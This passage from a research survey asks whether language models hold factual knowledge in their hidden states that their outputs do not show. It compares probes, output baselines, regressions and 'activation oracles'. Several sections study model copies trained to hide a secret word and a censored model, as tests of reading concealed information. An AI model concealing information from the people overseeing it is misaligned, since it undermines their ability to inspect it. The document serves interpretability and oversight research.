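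Researchers usually test this by comparing a probe with an output baseline, which is the best result they can get from the output probabilities alone. They count any advantage of the probe over that baseline as hidden knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found a large advantage on factual questions. Several later studies used other tasks and baselines and found a much smaller advantage.

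### Scoring what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues needed one measure that works for both probes and output probabilities. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, give every answer a score, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs ranked the right way round:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

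If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which counts as full knowledge of the fact. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The example has six candidate answers, with scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
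|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The three output baselines are probability, length-adjusted probability and P(True). Probability is the chance that the model writes exactly the given answer, calculated as the product of the answer's token probabilities. The length-adjusted version takes their geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower just for having more tokens. For P(True), the researchers show the model the question with one proposed answer and ask whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the "correct"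 option divided by the total for "correct" and "incorrect".

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" outscores every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" outscores three wrong answers and "Volvo" outscores two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

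K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe scored both correct answers below 0.5, so a rule that accepts only answers above 0.5 would reject both, even though K is 1.

K also compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't score well just by recognizing easy questions. Many probing studies instead pool the answers to all questions and report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and is right once. A probe that only recognizes easy questions could give every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard one the same low score. Its AUC would be 0.90 (counting ties as half), but its K would be 0, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on either question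 and K gives no credit for ties.

### The evidence for hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered every question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling. Another language model graded the answers. If the samples didn't include the dataset's correct answer, the researchers added it. They then scored every answer with the three output baselines and with a linear answer-scoring probe trained on other questions.

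The probe had a higher average K than every output baseline in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best baseline's, though the gap varied widely between models. At that average, a baseline K of 0.50 would correspond to a probe K of 0.70. P(True) was the best baseline every time, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one.

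On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That is about one in six of the questions where sampling failed completely. The figure falls from 9 to 7.2 percent if we count only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the spouse questions had more than 200 candidate answers each on average.

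But the wording of the answers might explain some of it. The probe's positive training examples matched the dataset's wording, while its negative examples were wrong answers sampled with a setting that makes unusual text more likely. A probe trained this way might learn to prefer standard names, and the correct answers the researchers added were in the dataset's standard form. A useful control would be to add an answer that is correct for a different question of the same kind, such as another manufacturer, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

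Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each way of choosing an answer was right, averaged over the three models:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from the 1,000 samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common answer among the samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer among the samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
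| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.3% |

The rise to 32.0 percent shows only that the probe can often recognize a correct answer when someone supplies it, which requires already knowing the answer. When the probe had only the model's own answers to choose from, it beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points and choosing the most probable answer by 1.4 points. The table omits choosing by P(True), the strongest output baseline, so even the 1.4-point gain may overstate what the hidden states added.

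The samples also included a correct answer on 44.3 percent of the questions, and the probe picked a correct one on little more than half of those. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for two families of reasoning models. On questions with short, checkable answers, its probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but choosing answers with the probe was barely better than majority voting. The probe also failed to detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently, which are the errors a reader would most need to correct.

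### When the model can see the options

Multiple-choice tests allow an output baseline that isn't among the three in *Inside-Out*. Researchers can label the options with letters, ask the model for a letter, and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", instead of scoring each option by the probability of its text after the question. This lets the model consider all the options before it answers, and an option doesn't lose points for being long or oddly worded.

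In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that generally picks the correct option more often than scoring by answer text does. Answers whose hidden states lie further along this direction get higher scores, as with a linear probe. But doing better than answer-text scoring doesn't show that the hidden states hold more than the output probabilities, because the model might choose better if it could compare the options.

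Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested models with all the options in the prompt. They trained linear probes to pick the correct option from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The table gives each model's own accuracy and how many points the probe gained or lost:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
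|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |

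On most of the knowledge tests, the probe hardly improved on the model's own choice. The large gains came on TruthfulQA and BBQ. Park and colleagues suggest that on these two tests, a bias toward definite answers overrides the models' knowledge.

Another possibility is that the probes learned what kind of answer tends to be correct on each test. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to decide, so the correct option is "undetermined". The language model chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. A probe trained on labeled BBQ questions can learn to favor the cautious option without extracting any facts. Cautious answers may also tend to be correct on TruthfulQA.

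Park and colleagues also edited the hidden states while the model was running, to move its choice toward the probe's. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7 percent to as much as 73.5 percent. Qwen improved much less. An edit at one layer added 1.8 points when the model could see the options and 2.5 points when it had to write the answer itself. Information that a probe reads can therefore improve written answers, but the gain was small, and the edit slightly lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

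### When the answer is lost at a threshold

A single badly placed cutoff can make a model's answers look worthless. Villuri and colleagues showed this with the small Qwen model that answered "YES" to all their logic questions. The model answers "YES" whenever its margin, the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", is above zero. Across the questions, the margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

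The margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.887 compared with 0.964 for the probe. So the researchers kept the margins and moved the cutoff. They chose the new cutoff using 29 of the test's 30 logical structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent.

Putting the cutoff at the median margin gave the same result without any labeled answers, and it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to about 82 percent. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and left the order of the questions largely unchanged, so most of their benefit also came from correcting the cutoff.

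Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Situation | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better cutoff |
| Concealed | Near chance | High | A reader of the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | No linear reader |

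The small model was mostly miscalibrated. The probe beat the margin by 0.076, a real but modest advantage that shrank to 0.010 in a 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The hidden states still helped a little. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 questions wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures was right on 63 percent of them.

The larger models could also fail by answering with neither "YES" nor "NO", a problem unrelated to the cutoff. This happened in 113 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 freely written responses, so it scored only 84.8 percent. Applying a fitted cutoff to its margin instead gave 94.2 percent.

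A second task asked whether an ant ended up at a certain position after a series of moves on a grid. When the small model had to follow two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, so the hidden states held some information that the margin did not capture. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The model had apparently not computed the position, so there was almost nothing for a probe to read.

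### How much of the disagreement is about the task?

A misplaced cutoff can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*. Lowering P(True) by 0.3 for every answer to a question would leave the answers in the same order, so K wouldn't change. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own judgment of each answer, which is close to the margin that Villuri and colleagues used. The probe's average advantage over similar baselines, in models of similar size, was 40 percent in *Inside-Out* and under 1 percent in the study by Villuri and colleagues.

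The tasks are probably part of the reason. In the logic and maze questions, the prompt contains everything the model needs to compute the answer. To answer a question about an obscure person's spouse, the model has to retrieve information from its weights, and it may retrieve enough to affect the hidden states without affecting the output much. We therefore can't infer much from the logic and maze results about how often this happens with facts.

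The multiple-choice studies are closer to factual recall, but their questions offer only a few options. *Inside-Out* used long lists of answers that the model itself had produced. The wrong answers in those lists are harder to reject because they are ones the model tends to produce. The average advantage of 40 percent could be specific to such difficult lists.

Asking the model to choose between two lettered answers might also reduce that advantage. P(True) scores one answer at a time, and on the Volvo question it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Researchers could instead label the two names A and B, ask the model which is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two letters. They would have to repeat each comparison with the names swapped, because an option's position can affect its probability. K is made up of such pairs of answers, so this method would suit it as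 an output baseline.

The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labeled questions, while the output baselines had no training. A fairer baseline would use the same questions to train a small model on the output scores. That model could learn, for instance, how much weight to give P(True) compared with the length-adjusted probability.

The study may also understate hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues used only linear probes, each on a single layer. A probe that combines several layers or detects more complicated patterns might find more.

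### True sentences, false sentences and a model's own answers

Early evidence that hidden states encode truth came from simple sentences. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Many of the false statements were easy to reject, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and then made it harder in two ways. They first replaced the false statements with ones that the language model found about as probable as the true ones, or even more probable. Then they dropped the templates and used the models' own answers to trivia questions. These are the average accuracies at the best layer, where guessing would give about 50 percent:

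| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 83% | 71% |
| Plausible false statements | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

The middle row is evidence for hidden knowledge. The researchers chose the false statements so that a sentence's probability would be little help in spotting them, yet the probe for Llama 2 still classified about three-quarters of the statements correctly on average. Its accuracy varied widely by topic and was 93 percent for statements about cities but 63 percent for statements about animals.

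The drop in the bottom row has several possible causes. Servedio and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right about half the time. This prevented the probe from scoring well just by recognizing easy questions. But it also selected the questions on which the model's answers were least consistent, so its hidden states may not have contained a clear answer. The two models are also several years old, and the results for the trivia answers don't include an output baseline, so the output probabilities might have done better or worse than the probe.

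By comparison, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mainly on questions the model could answer, pairing a right answer with a wrong one for each question. This gives the probe a better chance of learning what separates two answers to the same question.

Confident wrong answers are another hard case. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with output confidence on the half of each dataset where the model is most confident. On Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple true and false statements, a trained probe beat output confidence for all 15 models. The probe added little on datasets where confident answers were already right 74 to 83 percent of the time. Simple statements may be a favorable test, though, since the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* couldn't detect errors that a model repeated consistently in its own answers.

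### Baselines that a claim of hidden knowledge has to beat

Before claiming that a model has hidden knowledge, researchers should show that its hidden states identify correct answers better than every simple score from the output. For short factual answers, these scores are the probability of the answer (with and without an adjustment for length), P(True), and lettered choice. Researchers should try several prompt wordings for P(True) and lettered choice, since a badly worded prompt weakens the baseline and makes the hidden states look more informative.

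The scores should also be corrected for answers that the model favors regardless of the question. Take the earlier example in which a model ranks Sydney first and Canberra third for the capital of Australia. Researchers could run a second prompt that doesn't mention capitals, such as "A city in Australia is", and subtract its logits from the originals (all numbers are invented):

| City | Logit for the capital question | Logit for "A city in Australia is" | Difference |
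|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 14.0 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 13.2 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Canberra | 12.9 | 11.0 | 1.9 |

Asking for the capital raised Canberra's logit far more than the other cities' logits, so the corrected ranking puts Canberra first. If this worked across many questions, the model's low top-one accuracy would be mostly due to a bias toward famous cities, and the answers could be recovered without hidden states. The method depends on finding a good comparison prompt. A correction that Villuri and colleagues based on prompts without real content reached only 56 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for a fitted cutoff.

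Another baseline, self-consistency, uses repeated sampling. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tests probes on medical questions, samples three more answers and counts how many agree with the model's main answer. It also uses P(True) and the average entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

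A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting that the question is easy, which is often clear from its text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added about 3 points or less to the accuracy of the best such classifier on the 784 questions written for the study. Those of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on two public sets of trivia questions. Hidden states can clearly improve predictions of whether a model will be right, but these predictions don't identify the correct answer.

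The text of an answer can also show whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own logical conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had an AUC of 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

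The wording and length of short factual answers reveal less about whether they are correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) had a model answer trivia questions and then gave it a chance to change its answer. The words and lengths of the question and the first answer predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.585.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that knowledge that seems to be visible only inside a model may be knowledge the model recalls in some contexts but not others. If rewording the prompt or having the model write out its reasoning produces the right answer, no probe is needed to get that answer, though the probe may still have detected real information in the original run.

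After testing these baselines separately, researchers should combine them and measure how much the hidden states add. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does this for a different task, predicting when a model will rely on shortcuts in physics problems. A baseline fitted only to the entropy of the output had an AUC of 0.727. The hidden-state probe scored 0.033 higher, but that difference could easily have been chance. Adding the hidden states to a combination of other predictors raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, with a 95 percent interval for the gain of −0.001 to 0.137. The experiment had only 135 groups of problems, too few to establish whether the hidden states added anything.

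## Can a second model extract facts from the hidden states?

Probes that score candidates or name a birthplace are measuring tools. Petroni and colleagues envisioned a more practical tool, a downstream model that would extract facts and use them. The simplest such model is a regression, which maps a hidden state to a number.

### Estimating statistics with a regression

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) used regressions to estimate economic statistics. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, about 1,000 districts and regions in Europe, and 1,986 US-listed companies. Each dataset had 7 to 13 statistics, such as unemployment, income per person or total assets.

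Researchers gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and saved the last token's hidden state at layer 25 of 32. They then fitted a regression for each statistic, as with a linear probe.

A penalty on large weights makes it possible to fit the regression's 4,096 weights from few examples. The researchers tested the regression on counties in states absent from its training data, and compared its estimates with the numbers the language model wrote. They scored both by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one.

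The regression's advantage depended on how common the statistic was. For population and unemployment, the model's written answers were at least as good as the regression's. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression was much better. Across the US county and company data, it led by an average of about 0.16 for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. With only 50 labeled examples, it beat the written answers on nearly every statistic.

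QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen 2.5 32B, typically wrote about 1,800 tokens per estimate. A regression on Qwen 2.5 32B's hidden states was still more accurate than QwQ-32B's estimates on most statistics.

However, the written answers are a weak output baseline. For most county statistics, they clustered on a few values, so many counties tied. A model might write "4 percent" for two counties but assign more probability to higher figures for the poorer county. Averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would capture that difference without using hidden states.

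### Stored figures or estimates?

A regression can also predict a figure that the model never stored. Suppose a hidden state encodes that a county is poor and rural. The regression may learn from a few dozen examples that such counties have more overdue mortgages. It could then make a reasonable estimate for a county whose rate never appeared in the model's training text.

The regression seems to have mostly estimated the figures. The model's written answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, while the regression ranked the counties roughly correctly by population but didn't reproduce exact values. For companies, a prompt with only the company's name usually worked as well as one that also named the statistic, so the regression didn't seem to need the model to retrieve a particular figure.

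If the language model retrieved figures and encoded them in a standard way, a second model trained to extract some statistics should be able to extract others. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all but one statistic and tested it on the one left out. Its estimates were usually less accurate than the language model's written answers. They also trained a regression on state-level data and applied it to counties. For Llama, the regression ranked counties by population worse than chance, although population was the statistic Llama recalled best.

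The neural network did better when the researchers added the language model's written answers for the missing statistic to the network's training data. It then beat those answers by an average of 7.2 points of correlation, without training on any correct values for that statistic. A network can outperform the labels it was trained on if some of their errors cancel out.

The hidden states contained information that the other statistics lacked. When the researchers filled gaps in the county data, adding hidden states to the known statistics cut the average error by 14 percent. But that information could just as easily be a county's location or main industry as a stored figure.

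Estimation works for overdue mortgages because they depend on factors such as income. A particular person's birthplace can't be estimated that way, so the regression's success is weak evidence that a second model could extract such facts.

### A language model as the reader

Researchers must fit a new regression for each statistic, whereas a language model can take any question and answer in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about hidden states, also called activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model it will read.

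Suppose that the target is hiding a secret word. It processes a prompt, and the researchers save its hidden states at a layer about halfway through. They then write a separate prompt for the oracle, with the layer number, a row of question marks and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Each question mark is a placeholder for one saved hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the saved states at the placeholders:

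new vector = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder, *v* is the target's hidden state, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but rescales it to the length of *h*, so the oracle's later layers receive numbers of a manageable size. The oracle then writes its answer as usual, without receiving the target's prompt as text.

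The oracle learns to use these vectors by training on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it receives the hidden states of some tokens and predicts the words before or after those tokens. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive. The other 64,000 are questions about instructions given to the target, such as to talk like a pirate. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

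### Information that was never in the text

Most of these training tasks concern text given to the target. Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether oracles could recover information that the target had learned in training but that was not in its prompt.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a different word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The researchers asked each copy for the word and gave the resulting hidden states to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. Methods that only prompt the target model were competitive with the oracle and beat it on one of three tests of hidden information.

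Another test used 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food and a country of origin. The researchers trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person, gave it the prompt "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about the person. In three open models, the oracle was right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy of the model in the same role. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 percent of the time.

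The oracle had never trained on these people, so its advantage suggests that it extracted something the target had learned. But part of that advantage might come from training that made the oracle better at giving short, definite answers. The oracles for the open models also recovered far less than their targets could produce, since those targets correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people. The targets' performance depended on the question format, though, and they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

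### Is the reader using its own knowledge?

A reader can also answer correctly by reconstructing the target's prompt, which researchers call text inversion, or by using facts from its own weights.

The 2025 study that defined privileged information tested text inversion by splitting the job in two. The researchers trained one model to reconstruct the target's prompt from hidden states. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3 model and asked it the question. The table compares this method with a reader trained to answer questions directly from the hidden states:

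| Question | Trained reader | Reconstruct the text, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% |
| The country a food comes from | 45% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% |
| The company that makes a product | 67% | 68% |
| The constellation a star is in | 41% | 42% |

The trained reader was clearly better only on the two questions about athletes. On the other questions, it could have done as well by detecting which country or product the text mentioned and answering from memory.

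The same researchers created PersonaQA, the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. In one version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up attributes that no other model could know. The reader had trained on none of the people:

| Attribute | Fits the name | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
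| Favorite food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Favorite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favorite sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Favorite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The reader did fairly well when the right answer fit a stereotype and failed almost completely when it didn't. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the reader's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the shuffled ones.

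The hidden states contained at least some of the information that the language-model reader failed to extract. In a follow-up with 200 people and up to ten made-up options per attribute, a linear probe was right 25 percent of the time on people it hadn't trained on, compared with 10 percent by chance. The language-model reader, though larger and more flexible, still scored zero, even after it had itself learned about the made-up attributes.

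Another way to check a reader is to withhold the hidden states. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) did this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, with an oracle for Qwen3, a Chinese model that avoids topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine tests with hidden states and in seven without them. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, with the censored facts already in its weights, and its training seems to have made it more likely to discuss them. Nine tests are too few to compare the two conditions precisely, but they show that the oracle could succeed without hidden states. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control for all future tests of oracles.

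### Facts that only the target knows

Secret words avoid both problems, because the target's prompt doesn't contain the word and a reader trained on the original model can't have learned a particular copy's word from its training.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model, the reader, to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The training needs no questions or labeled answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied readers of this kind, without retraining them, to copies of a model that were hiding different words. All the copies received the same message, so the readers couldn't identify the word by reconstructing the message. They still named the right word at 12 to 25 percent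 of the message's token positions.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the secret-word test on four oracles, with 20 words and 6,000 samples per oracle. Without hidden states, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5 percent of the time. They compared the oracle's written answer with a forced choice, in which they computed the probability of each of the 20 words and took the highest:

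| Oracle | Written answer | Choice from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

The written answers were correct well over 5 percent of the time, the chance rate for 20 candidates, so the oracles did extract information from the targets. But the oracles had the same problem they were supposed to solve, because their written answers could be wrong even when their probabilities favored the right word. A wrong written answer was usually a generic word like "secret" or "password" that wasn't among the candidates. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still had the highest probability of the 20.

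A reader can therefore rank the right answer fairly high and fail to write it, just as the target can. Jakkli and colleagues describe a test in which an oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems. It kept repeating numbers such as 10 and 12, even for 1 + 1. They note that the right number might still have ranked high among its predictions, but they didn't test this rigorously.

A reader's accuracy can also depend on which layer the hidden states come from. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers for Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6 percent of the time with hidden states from halfway through the target and 41 percent of the time with states from three-quarters of the way through.

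### Knowing when the reader is right

A downstream model that is wrong more than half the time could still be useful if its confidence ratings helped identify the correct answers. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless for this purpose. The Gemma-2-9B oracle answered 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average to its wrong answers than to its correct ones.

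Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. A correct answer had a higher confidence than an incorrect one 72 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the oracle. With the forced choice, which requires a list of candidates, the figure was 92 to 96 percent, and at least 90 percent of the more confident half of the answers were correct for every oracle.

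In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), the oracle named the secret word 46.6 percent of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. The filter therefore left about 18 correct answers per 100 cases, compared with about 47 without it.

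Bauer and colleagues also improved the training examples and gave the oracle hidden states from several layers at once. This made its answers more specific, but they still often included false details. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never did significantly better. A language model may be more convenient to use than a probe without extracting more information.

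### Blind spots from training

Training an oracle on the exact model it will read seems like an obvious improvement. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that it can have the opposite effect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and then trained a separate oracle on each copy's hidden states. These are the results for copies that trained only on the word game and gave helpful hints:

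| The oracle had trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on a model hiding the word did worst at recovering it, though it might have been expected to do best. A plausible reason is that the hidden word affected the target's states in every training example, whatever the question, but didn't help the oracle find the right answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The failure was specific to that word. When a target was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

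A linear probe on the oracle's hidden states near the last layer identified the word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance, so the information was still inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training only in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. A negative answer from a trained reader may therefore reflect the reader's training more than the target's hidden states.

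A LessWrong post on oracles trained without a safe base model describes a similar blind spot for behavior. Oracles trained on a model that already had an unusual habit rarely detected it. According to the post, a version of the model without the behavior may not exist, because some behaviors develop during the main training. Likewise, there may be no copy of a large model that is otherwise the same but never learned an ordinary fact, such as the capital of Australia.

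### The missing experiment

None of these studies selected facts that the target model ranked near the top but not first. The oracle tests used words that the target had learned to hide, or attributes that it could usually state. Ravfogel and colleagues ran the closest test, using facts ranked in the top three, including those ranked first.

By contrast, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*, kept only facts that a model ranked first, which was 34 to 47 percent of the LAMA facts for four small models. They trained each model to pick out the sentence stating a given fact from many false or irrelevant ones, and it succeeded on 78 to 82 percent of facts absent from that training. So models sometimes fail to use even the facts they rank first in a new task. But each model was tested on this task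 after its own weights were changed, so the experiment doesn't show what a second model could extract from the original's hidden states.

A direct test could begin with 10,000 invented people, each randomly assigned one of 200 birthplaces so that no one's birthplace can be guessed from their name. Researchers would train a target model on biographies of these people. Each biography should be written in several wordings, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that facts learned from a single wording can be unreadable. Some people should appear more often than others, so that the model learns some birthplaces well and others only partly.

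The researchers would then prompt the target for each person's birthplace, rank all 200 towns as complete answers, and save the hidden states from the same run. The facts of interest are those where the right town ranks second to fifth. If the target had learned nothing, chance would put 4/200, or 2 percent, of the 10,000 people in this group. That is 200 people, so the group must be much larger than that before it can mostly reflect knowledge.

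The reader model should be a copy of the target from before it trained on the biographies. It would learn to read hidden states using some of the people, then answer questions about others. Its training should also include people whose correct birthplace the target ranked first. Otherwise, the reader could learn that the target's top answer is always wrong and score 25 percent by guessing among the next four.

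Every version of the reader would receive the question and the target's five highest-ranked towns with their probabilities. One version would also receive the person's hidden states, while the other would receive those of a different person. The results for towns ranked second to fifth might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| List and the wrong person's hidden states | List and the right person's hidden states | Likely explanation |
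|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | This reader can't recover the facts from either source |
| 40% | 41% | The ranked list is enough, and the hidden states aren't needed |
| 10% | 40% | The hidden states help to identify the right town |

If the hidden states didn't help, the researchers would need two more checks. The first is whether the reader model can recover birthplaces that the target ranked first, using the hidden states without the list. If it can't, it is too weak to test the other birthplaces. The second is to run a linear probe on the same states, since probes have found information that language-model readers missed.

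Repeating the test with real facts would require a reader that doesn't know them, such as a smaller model from another developer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that such a reader is feasible. A small trained network translated the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B into vectors that Qwen3-4B could use. On questions about facts in the text Llama had processed, Qwen's answers scored 0.265 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers, close to the 0.295 scored by a Llama reader. Showing that the smaller model lacks a fact would be harder. It may fail to name a birthplace but still recognize it in a list of five, so the researchers would have to test it on the same list without the hidden states.

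## How do the results vary across model families?

Researchers have run most of these experiments on open models from four families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. The families differ widely on some measures and hardly at all on others. A family may score low because its facts are harder to recover, or because the test doesn't suit its tokenizer or prompt format.

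### Long lists of tokens

The hits@k scores published by Tao and colleagues vary a great deal. The table shows eight of their nine models on popular DBpedia subjects. The last column, calculated from their scores, takes the questions with no match in the first 50 tokens and gives the share that gained one in the next 50:

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | Hits@5 | Hits@100 | Late matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
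| Llama-2-13B | 8.4% | 23.0% | 70.9% | 31% |
| Llama-2-70B | 16.0% | 25.9% | 70.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 32.8% | 73.8% | 29% |
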